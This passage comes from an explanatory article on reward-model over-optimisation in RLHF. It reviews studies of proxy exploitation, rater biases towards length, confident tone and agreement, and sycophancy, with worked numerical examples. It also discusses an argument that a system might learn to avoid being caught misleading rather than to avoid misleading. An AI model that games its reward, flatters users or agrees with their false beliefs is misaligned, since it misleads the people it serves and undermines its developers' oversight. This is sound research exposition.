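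How much harm a small shared error can do depends on its form. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studied systems that infer a reward from demonstrations of human behaviour, usually by assuming that people are more likely to take better actions. In the worst case, even a small mismatch between the assumed and true behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under mild extra conditions, however, the error grows at most in proportion to the mismatch. In tests with various simulated biases and one derived from real demonstrations, small mismatches did not cause large errors when these conditions were likely to hold. Ratings are a different kind of data, but the result gives some reason to think that a shared bias need not ruin the reward, and that a better model of how people choose can improve it.

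### Is over-optimisation a kind of overfitting?

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation by what the scores measure. In overfitting, accuracy improves on the training data and degrades on held-out data, but both figures measure the same task. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy "was never quite right". In *Lecture 9*, Lambert adds that the proxy score improves even on validation data, and calls this a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. For example, a policy that had memorised its training prompts would score worse on new articles, whereas one that has learned that raters like a confident tone can score well on any article.

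This contrast describes rater bias well but does not fit distribution shift. In the experiments with an artificial rater, the labels were correct by definition. The reward models went wrong because their predictions of those labels did not generalise to the policy's new outputs.

In one of Lambert's own examples, researchers at Anthropic split a set of human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. Lambert presents this as over-optimisation, but it also fits his description of overfitting, because the two reward models had learned the same task from different splits of the data. The experiment could not have revealed rater bias, because a bias present throughout the data would have raised both scores.

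He counts overfitting of the reward model among the possible causes of over-optimisation, so the two are not strict alternatives. Overfitting can make the reward model a worse proxy, which a policy can then exploit.

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein uses "overfitting" much more broadly. To make an image classifier do well on test images, developers have to train it on different images and use an objective other than accuracy, because accuracy is unsuitable for the usual training methods. Both the training images and the objective are proxies. At first the proxy and the goal improve together, but once training has exploited what they have in common, the goal stops improving. Sohl-Dickstein calls this overfitting and treats it as an example of Goodhart's law. His definition includes rater bias because it covers a wrong objective as well as a limited sample.

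Much of the disagreement with Lambert is therefore about terminology. Sohl-Dickstein reserves the "strong version" of Goodhart's law for cases where the goal gets worse in absolute terms. In a footnote, he distinguishes this from simple overfitting, where performance on the proxy merely becomes better than performance on the goal. In an update to the essay, he welcomes "overoptimization" as a name for the strong version. Other researchers use "overfitting to weak supervision" to describe a capable model learning the mistakes of a less capable supervisor. This too results from wrong labels rather than a small sample.

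The essay makes two claims that go beyond terminology. One is that optimising a proxy efficiently makes performance on the goal get worse for almost any goal and proxy. This is too strong as a general law, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the goal and the proxy occur.

Sohl-Dickstein proposes, as a useful analogy, that remedies for overfitting may also carry over to Goodhart's law in general. His list starts with choosing better proxies, which would plainly help with rater bias. Increasing a model's capacity is a less promising remedy to borrow. He fitted three models to the same ten data points. A model with 4 parameters approximated the points smoothly, one with 10 could fit them only by swinging wildly in between, and one with 10,000 passed through them smoothly. The largest model avoids the swings, but if all ten points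 were too high, it would still fit those wrong values.

### When ordinary regularisation helps

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, rejects the analogy with overfitting for a different kind of system, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns somewhat as a brain does, with a reward function that gradually shapes what it wants. If this shaping goes on too long, the system's desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting and argues that it has little to do with textbook overfitting, although he sometimes uses that term for it.

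The textbook remedies for overfitting include stopping training early, penalising large parameters (weight decay) and randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout). They rely on the true pattern being simpler than the noise, so that a model learns the pattern first and can be constrained before it fits the noise. For the same remedies to work against errors in a reward, the intended goal would have to be simpler than the unintended ones. John Wentworth's 2020 essay "Alignment by Default" describes such a case, in which a system might learn actual human values before it learned the more complicated details of how people collected the data.

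Byrnes doubts that the intended goal is reliably simpler. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading", which both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn the latter first, because people show annoyance when they catch someone misleading them. Training would then go wrong from the first update, so stopping early would not recover a good version.

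Whether regularisation removes a rater bias as well as overfitting can depend on how strong the bias is. Suppose a reward model scores summaries by adding up three independent features on the same scale: quality, surface appeal, and whether the word "tram" appears. From a small sample it estimates weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Raters favour surface appeal, but they do not care about the word, so its weight is a coincidence. A common form of regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, which in this simple setting lowers each positive weight by the same amount and stops at zero. Lowering them by 0.15 leaves 0.85, 0.35 and 0, which removes the coincidence but not the bias towards surface appeal. Lowering them by 0.5 removes the bias too and leaves quality with a weight of 0.5. But if raters cared more about appeal than about quality, with a weight of 1.2 for appeal and 1 for quality,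 a penalty large enough to remove appeal would also remove quality.

Regularisation can therefore reduce rater bias, but only when the ratings reflect the intended goal more strongly than the bias. Feature strength has the same role here as simplicity in Byrnes's argument. Saturated feedback is unfavourable because differences in quality no longer affect the ratings, while differences in appeal still do.

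Byrnes also distinguishes his argument from the KL penalty in RLHF, which limits distribution shift by restraining a policy's behaviour. He is concerned with a system's motivations, and he expects a capable AGI to need to behave in unfamiliar ways. His essay is therefore not evidence that KL penalties fail.

Early stopping can also help against rater bias. The ceiling model has no overfitting, yet the best time to stop is when quality reaches 2, so a run that benefits from early stopping has not necessarily overfitted. But developers cannot rely on the usual signal to stop, a decline on held-out data, because biased ratings keep rising after performance on the goal has peaked.

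*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The penalty made the true score level off sooner, but the score at any given KL divergence was no better than without it. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### How the failures combine

Policy training can turn an error that barely affects held-out test results into the policy's main behaviour. Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one output in a thousand, which it scores three points too high. Its accuracy on a held-out test would be close to perfect. But at β = 0.25, policy training multiplies the odds of the overrated outputs by exp(12), or about 163,000, so they make up 99% of the optimal policy's outputs.

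Any of the three causes could explain the extra three points. The output might resemble one that won a single comparison by chance, it might be a kind the raters never saw, or the raters might really like it. In each case the overrated outputs go from very rare to dominant, so distribution shift usually accompanies the other two failures and can hide them. A developer who finds that the new outputs look nothing like the old ones still doesn't know whether the raters would approve of them or whether that approval would be deserved.

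The errors can also offset each other. In the ceiling model, raters give half a point for each point of surface appeal. If the reward model learns this weight exactly, then at L = 8 the goal is back at 0. If it underestimates the weight as 0.3, the policy gains less appeal and the goal is 0.8. If it overestimates the weight as 0.8, the goal falls to −1.2. Predicting the raters more accurately would therefore improve the policy's outputs if the reward model had overestimated the weight, but worsen them if it had underestimated it. Experiments by Stiennon and colleagues suggest that overestimates occur, since their reward model favoured long summaries more than people did.

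Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do not by themselves reduce performance on the goal, so a decline must have another cause. The decline does not show which of the three failures is responsible, because textbook overfitting can also reduce performance on fresh data, as with the model that swings wildly between data points.

Fixing one failure can expose or worsen another. When developers suspect distribution shift, they can collect ratings of the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model on them. If the raters can still judge those outputs, R becomes a better guide to both H and U. If the new outputs are all above the raters' ceiling, the new ratings vary only with surface appeal, and a reward model fitted to them alone would give quality no weight. Retraining from the original policy with this reward model and L = 4 would produce average quality of 0 and average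 appeal of 2, for a goal value of −1, compared with 1 for the reward model fitted to the full range of outputs. Keeping the older comparisons in the dataset avoids this loss, because they record choices made when raters could still see differences in quality.

The final check, asking better-informed judges, can miss biases that the judges share with the raters. Someone who has read the article will notice that the council postponed the tram line rather than cancelling it, but may be as impressed by a confident tone as the raters were. Such judges would catch the factual error but not the bias towards confidence, so the reward model's agreement with them would overstate how well it tracks the goal.

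## What do experiments on over-optimisation measure?

Researchers measure over-optimisation by training a policy against one judge, usually a reward model, and scoring its outputs with a different judge. Comparing the two scores cannot reveal errors that both judges make, so each experiment measures only the part of the error on which its judges differ.

### People as the final judge

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. They found that light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, their preference for the summaries fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

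The researchers called this overfitting, but their experiment could not distinguish textbook overfitting from distribution shift, since either would make the reward model mispredict ratings of the new summaries. They pointed to the model's limited capacity and its small, narrow training set. Rater bias cannot explain the gap, because the raters disliked the summaries that the reward model favoured. If the summaries really were getting worse, the raters' feedback had not saturated completely either, because they noticed the decline.

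The same team tested other proxies with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n summaries and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. When the score was ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, human preference peaked with less optimisation and at a substantially lower level than when the score came from a reward model, which was the better proxy.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used human judges to test chat assistants at the AI company Anthropic. They saved copies of a policy at several points in its training. Crowdworkers talked to two copies at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings implies how often each will win. The policy improved significantly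 during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

A significant part of that gap came from the test conditions. The reward model's predictions were based on single replies that the policy added to other models' conversations, while in the crowdworkers' conversations the copies under test had written the earlier replies too. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its scores came closer to the crowdworkers' verdict. A gap between predicted and actual ratings can therefore overstate how far a policy has exploited its reward model if the ratings come from different kinds of conversation.

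### Splitting the ratings in half

Fresh human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues also ran the split test that Lambert cites as an example of over-optimisation. They trained separate reward models on the two halves of their comparisons, using seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The scores from the two halves diverged at about 150,000 training samples, with the reward model used in training giving the higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

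Early in training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as in the ceiling model. Bai and colleagues offered a general explanation. If training changes the policy by a small amount δ, the average reward changes in proportion to δ, because the starting policy has not yet been optimised for reward and is unlikely to be at a peak. The KL divergence grows as δ², because it has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy. Reward therefore grows as the square root of the KL divergence.

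The split test exposes errors that differ between the halves, such as those caused by coincidences in one sample. It can miss many errors caused by distribution shift, because both sets of reward models learned from the same kinds of output and may misjudge new kinds in the same way. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive for this reason. The point where the scores diverge is therefore best read as the latest point at which the reward model became unreliable, since shared errors may have begun earlier.

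The same project had a problem that no split of the data would have revealed. Many early policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. When collecting data on harmful requests, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies. The comparisons therefore taught the reward model what to avoid, but little about what a thoughtful answer looks like. Evasive replies scored near the top of the range. Two reward models trained on separate halves of this data would both have lacked examples of better answers.

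Bai and colleagues also labelled a sample of comparisons themselves, which gives rare evidence about U − H, the raters' own error. The reward models agreed most with the crowdworkers, as we would expect if the models had learned some of the crowdworkers' shared habits. But the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did, probably because training had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' random errors. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because reward-model accuracy was several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set.

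### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring how quality changes as optimisation increases takes so many ratings that they would be too expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the one it scored higher as better, so the labels contained no random error. The researchers kept back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used the gold model to measure the quality of outputs optimised against those reward models.

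*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same design. It explains that the gold model is much larger in order to imitate real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture fully.

Gao and his co-authors tested both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the KL divergence directly from the number of samples:

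KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and G for the gold score, measured from zero at the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n sampling: G = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain from optimisation, and b describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The researchers associated b mainly with extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves beyond the outputs that the reward model can score reliably.

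Suppose best-of-n sampling has a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen here for illustration.

| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gold score G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 in this example and corresponds to choosing among about 147 samples. Choosing among 1,000 instead lowers the score only slightly, and it would return to zero at about 24 million samples. If a better reward model lowered b to 0.2, the peak would rise to 1.25 and move to about 1,400 samples.

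For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and falls back to zero at 55. The formula for the gold score fails near the starting policy, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to successfully predict the gold scores for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that over-optimisation against a fixed artificial judge follows a regular curve.

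### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL scale

Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly following the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted reward models of every size, and b fell as the reward model grew. In the example above, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The coefficients changed less regularly when the researchers varied the amount of data.

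Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. They trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster, though both policies were far smaller than current models.

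Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement or deterioration. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be well past the peak gold score for one method and short of it for another. The two methods looked more alike when gold scores were plotted against the reward model's own score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what retraining the reward model would achieve. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and fit a new reward model to fresh labels before each one. Each stage adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

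G = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 5, a single stage gives a gold score of 0.98 and two stages give 2.71. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage, that the distances add up, and that the fresh labels are right. Only an artificial rater guarantees correct labels. The formula must also break down when stages become very short.

### When the gold model is wrong

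One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a small reward model scored highest was the correct answer, "A sponge". Of 100, the highest-scoring was about a tornado. The reward model's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34, a typical case of over-optimisation. But of 30,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

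By the experiment's definition, the pothole is the best of these answers. Anyone who knows the riddle can see that the gold model is wrong, but in the experiment that mistake counts as an improvement. This is only one question, and scores on individual questions are more erratic than averages. Still, it illustrates what Gao and colleagues named as the main limitation of their work. Labels can also differ from what people really want, and the design does not capture this separate source of over-optimisation.

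A bigger gold model does not remove this limitation, because the experiment still treats that model's preferences as correct. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model to supervise reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its scaling law held across model sizes and for two ways of optimising the policy, and it fitted better than the alternatives tested. The law gives an upper limit on attainable reward, so it levels off where the formulas of Gao and colleagues turn down.

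### Separating overfitting from over-optimisation

*Iterative Data Smoothing*, by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, studies how over-optimisation of a policy relates to overfitting of its reward model, which can begin after about one pass through the comparisons. The paper traces both problems to random error in comparisons that appear too rarely in the dataset.

In their simplest example, a policy chooses among three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, a reward model fitted to convergence scores it infinitely far above option 1. Without a KL penalty, the policy then over-optimises this overfitted reward model by always choosing option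 3, which has a true reward of 0.

The example also suggests why developers often stop after one pass. If all options start with equal scores, a single training step moves each score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 would typically have about 460 more wins than losses, while option 3 would have only one more, so option 3's lucky win has almost no effect until further training magnifies it.

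Zhu and colleagues then tried the idea on language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, and this time the labels included random errors because the researchers sampled them using the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. The researchers then trained policies against the version of each reward model that had done best on held-out comparisons. These policies still over-optimised within a few thousand steps, so stopping reward-model training before it overfit was not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

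Their alternative method moves each label towards the reward model's prediction after every pass through the data. Labels for frequently compared pairs stay close to the observed win rate, while those for rarely compared pairs move towards a tie. With this method, held-out predictions kept improving and the policy's true reward kept growing.

If raters share a bias towards confident summaries, however, the bias will appear in many comparisons, and the method will preserve it like anything else the data supports well. The researchers accepted that bias might contribute to both problems, but their experiments could not test this because the same model supplied both the labels and the true reward.

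### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimisation leads to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to score unfamiliar outputs during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

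With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Their decline began before any comparison was repeated, so memorisation of repeated examples is an unlikely explanation. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it, and showed little or none with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected outputs instead of pushing them ever further apart.

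Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a training objective that leaves too much undetermined. The objective depends only on how the probability of the preferred output changes relative to that of the rejected one. If both begin at 10%, and training lowers the preferred output to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the preferred output becomes five times as likely as the rejected one, which satisfies the objective. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to outputs that nobody compared, and nothing in the data ensures that these are good. In the experiments, performance improved at first as the probabilities of preferred outputs fell, and deteriorated only beyond a certain point.

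Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data supports a rise and then a fall as d increases, but it doesn't show which formula is right, so extrapolating either to much heavier optimisation would be risky.

GPT-4 has the same role here as the gold model. It was also trained on human feedback, so it may share some of the preferences that the policies learn from the comparisons. A policy that learns to produce a feature GPT-4 rates highly would win more often, whether or not its summaries were better.

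### Can held-out accuracy predict the damage?

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons could warn developers how much optimisation it can withstand, but the evidence for this is weak, and later work is less encouraging than earlier work. Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same held-out loss to be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence that they are. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. For the direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

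These findings are compatible. A reward model thousands of times larger than another will usually be more accurate and more robust, so accuracy helps predict robustness across a wide range of model sizes. When two models are similarly accurate, their robustness depends on which outputs they misjudge, because policy training can turn a rare, overrated output into the policy's usual one.

Accuracy also depends on which outputs the test contains. Bai and colleagues tested the same reward model on comparisons from three successive stages of their project, each with better outputs than the last. It predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time at the earliest stage, then 70%, then 67%. They inferred that good outputs are harder to tell apart, but accuracy would fall in much the same way if crowdworkers had begun to miss differences in quality and were choosing more randomly.

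Some researchers look for warning signs inside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the January 2026 paper that describes the apologising policy, compares the policy's internal activations on eight over-optimised responses with those on eight normal ones. The two groups differed markedly. The paper proposes a reward model that uses these activations and adapts as the policy changes, which could help with distribution shift. But somebody first had to decide which eight responses were over-optimised, and nobody can do that for a fault they have not recognised.

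### Errors that every judge shares

In the ceiling model, the goal has fallen back to 0 at L = 8, but all of these experiments would still indicate success. Fresh raters would also give a high rating. Two reward models trained on separate halves of the ratings would both predict that high rating, and so would a gold model trained on the same raters' ratings.

Most real runs probably combine rater error with reward-model error, which makes the results easy to misread. Adding a third feature to the ceiling model, repetition (z), shows how. The reward model's training data contained only small amounts of repetition, and the model adds 0.2 points to the score per unit of z. Raters and developers both dislike repetition and deduct z²/2. The best policy under the reward model then has z = 0.2L, with quality and appeal as before.

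| L | Reward model's score | Human rating H | Intended goal U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 2.42 | 1.42 |
| 6.25 | 3.81 | 2.78 | −0.34 |
| 10 | 4.90 | 2.50 | −2.50 |

In the first two columns of scores, the reward model's score keeps climbing while human preference rises and then falls, as Stiennon and colleagues also found. Human preference peaks at L = 6.25, but the goal peaks at L = 2, when raters can no longer see improvements in quality. A developer who stopped at the peak in human preference would have a policy worse than the untrained one.

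## Which rater biases do models learn and amplify?

Researchers can track a bias without a trustworthy judge of quality if they can measure the favoured feature directly. Word counts measure length, and researchers have followed the bias towards long answers from raters' preferences to the reward model's scores to the trained policy's output. There is less evidence on confident tone, and most recent work concerns agreement with the user.

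### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains 19,600 examples in which people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, with upvotes in place of ratings. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of replies that a language model wrote under instructions designed to make one better than the other, so no person chose between them. The Llama models are long out of date, so the study's figures are not a guide to current assistants.

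In all three datasets, the preferred output was slightly more likely to be the longer one. The reward models' scores rose strongly with length, and the policies then wrote longer outputs.

| Dataset | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before training (tokens) | Average length after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
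| Stack | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, rewards within bands barely changed, so nearly all the gain came from longer outputs. The 2% is uncertain because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which held the average length to 120 tokens, the share was 15%. Stack's outputs were already close to the length limit, which left less room to raise rewards by writing more.

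Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target length. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the full reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. OpenAI models judged the comparisons instead of humans, and the researchers warned that these models might also favour long outputs.

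Length alone cannot explain those wins, however. The longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these samples were longer than the outputs of the policies trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policies learned to write more descriptively instead.

Much of this length bias is probably part of H − R, the reward model's error in predicting ratings. The raters' choices favoured length only slightly, and Stiennon and colleagues had already found a reward model that favoured length more than people did. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons for length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. This suggests that it had learned little about the raters' choices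 apart from length.

### Confident and positive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked annotators to judge them. The annotators preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also influenced which errors they reported, so asking raters to mark mistakes instead of choosing a favourite may not remove the bias. The annotators' overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

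These findings support both assumptions of the ceiling model, that raters overlook some aspects of quality and that they reward surface appeal. The evidence for the later stages is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes outputs disproportionately assertive, and they did not study what reward models contribute.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model with 435 million parameters before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

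Training on the ratings mostly strengthened the preferences the developers wanted. A harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before this training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. A reward model can therefore inherit a stylistic bias from its earlier training, and new ratings may reduce it.

Positive tone still unduly influenced the reward model. Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters' original choices fell from 74% to 71%. If the rewriting made the preferred text less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other text rose by 13%. But nobody rated the rewritten texts, and the raters might have switched too, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward model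 is more sensitive to tone than people are.

Some of the remaining 26% disagreement probably comes from rater mistakes or near ties rather than reward-model errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. However, the models could also share a misunderstanding of what is helpful.

### Agreement with the user

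Sycophancy became a public issue when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but researchers had measured it earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user weakly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

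To test whether ratings encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

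A rater preference only six points above chance can still matter after optimisation. If raters pick one reply over another 56% of the time, policy training with a KL coefficient β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by 124. But raters in the same data also preferred truthful replies. When a user is wrong, a reply that agrees with them gains from the preference for agreement and loses from the preference for truth, so the effect of training depends on which preference is stronger.

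Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2 and found that heavier optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. They then gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Selecting replies by the resulting scores produced more truthful ones than selecting by the original scores, so the original scores had ranked some truthful replies below less truthful ones.

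In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of newer open models, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to release. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint. If it is already present after supervised fine-tuning, optimisation against ratings cannot be its only source. Ratings may still amplify it, and a theory published the same year describes when they do.

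### When does optimisation increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Each reply either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The starting policy agrees with probability p, and training follows the exact solution for the optimal policy, which weights each reply by exp(R/β). If w_A is the average weight of the starting policy's agreeing replies and w_C that of its correcting ones, the probability of agreement after training is

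p · w_A / [p · w_A + (1 − p) · w_C]

Optimisation therefore increases agreement exactly when w_A is larger than w_C. If optimisation is light, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, so agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring replies increasingly dominate w_A and w_C, so the direction of the effect can reverse.

Suppose a user writes that the council has cancelled the tram line and asks what will replace it, but the council has only postponed the line. The starting policy accepts this mistake in 20% of its replies. Replies that correct it all score 1. Of the replies that accept it, 95% score 0, and the other 5%, which are unusually warm and fluent, score 2.

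| Penalty strength β | Average weight of agreeing replies | Average weight of correcting replies | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 150 | 55 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 24 million | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Replies that correct the mistake score 1 on average and replies that agree with it score only 0.1, so light optimisation makes the policy more truthful. But heavier optimisation makes nearly every reply agree with the mistake. A developer who checked the average rewards, or the policy at β = 1, would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which a few excellent corrections eventually overcome an average preference for agreement.

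The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the starting policy almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. This holds for light optimisation, but a large enough reward advantage can still make a rare reply common.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. It multiplies a reply's starting probability by n · u^(n − 1), where u is the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher. With 16 samples, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Best-of-n sampling therefore increases agreement if agreement is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies.

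### From the raters' preferences to the reward

Shapira and colleagues also ask which rater preferences would make agreement score higher. To isolate the raters' contribution, they assume unlimited data and a reward model that can match the preferences exactly. Under these assumptions, only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one matter. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply in such a pair, the log-odds of that choice are log[P/(1 − P)]. When the average log-odds across all such pairs is positive, agreeing replies have the higher average reward, and light optimisation increases agreement.

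Light optimisation can reduce agreement even when raters usually choose it. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of choosing the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, and a 1% chance in the tenth, where that reply endorses something plainly dangerous. They then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Light optimisation would make the model agree less, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. If the reward model fits the preferences only approximately, optimisation still amplifies the raters' bias towards agreement as long as that bias exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

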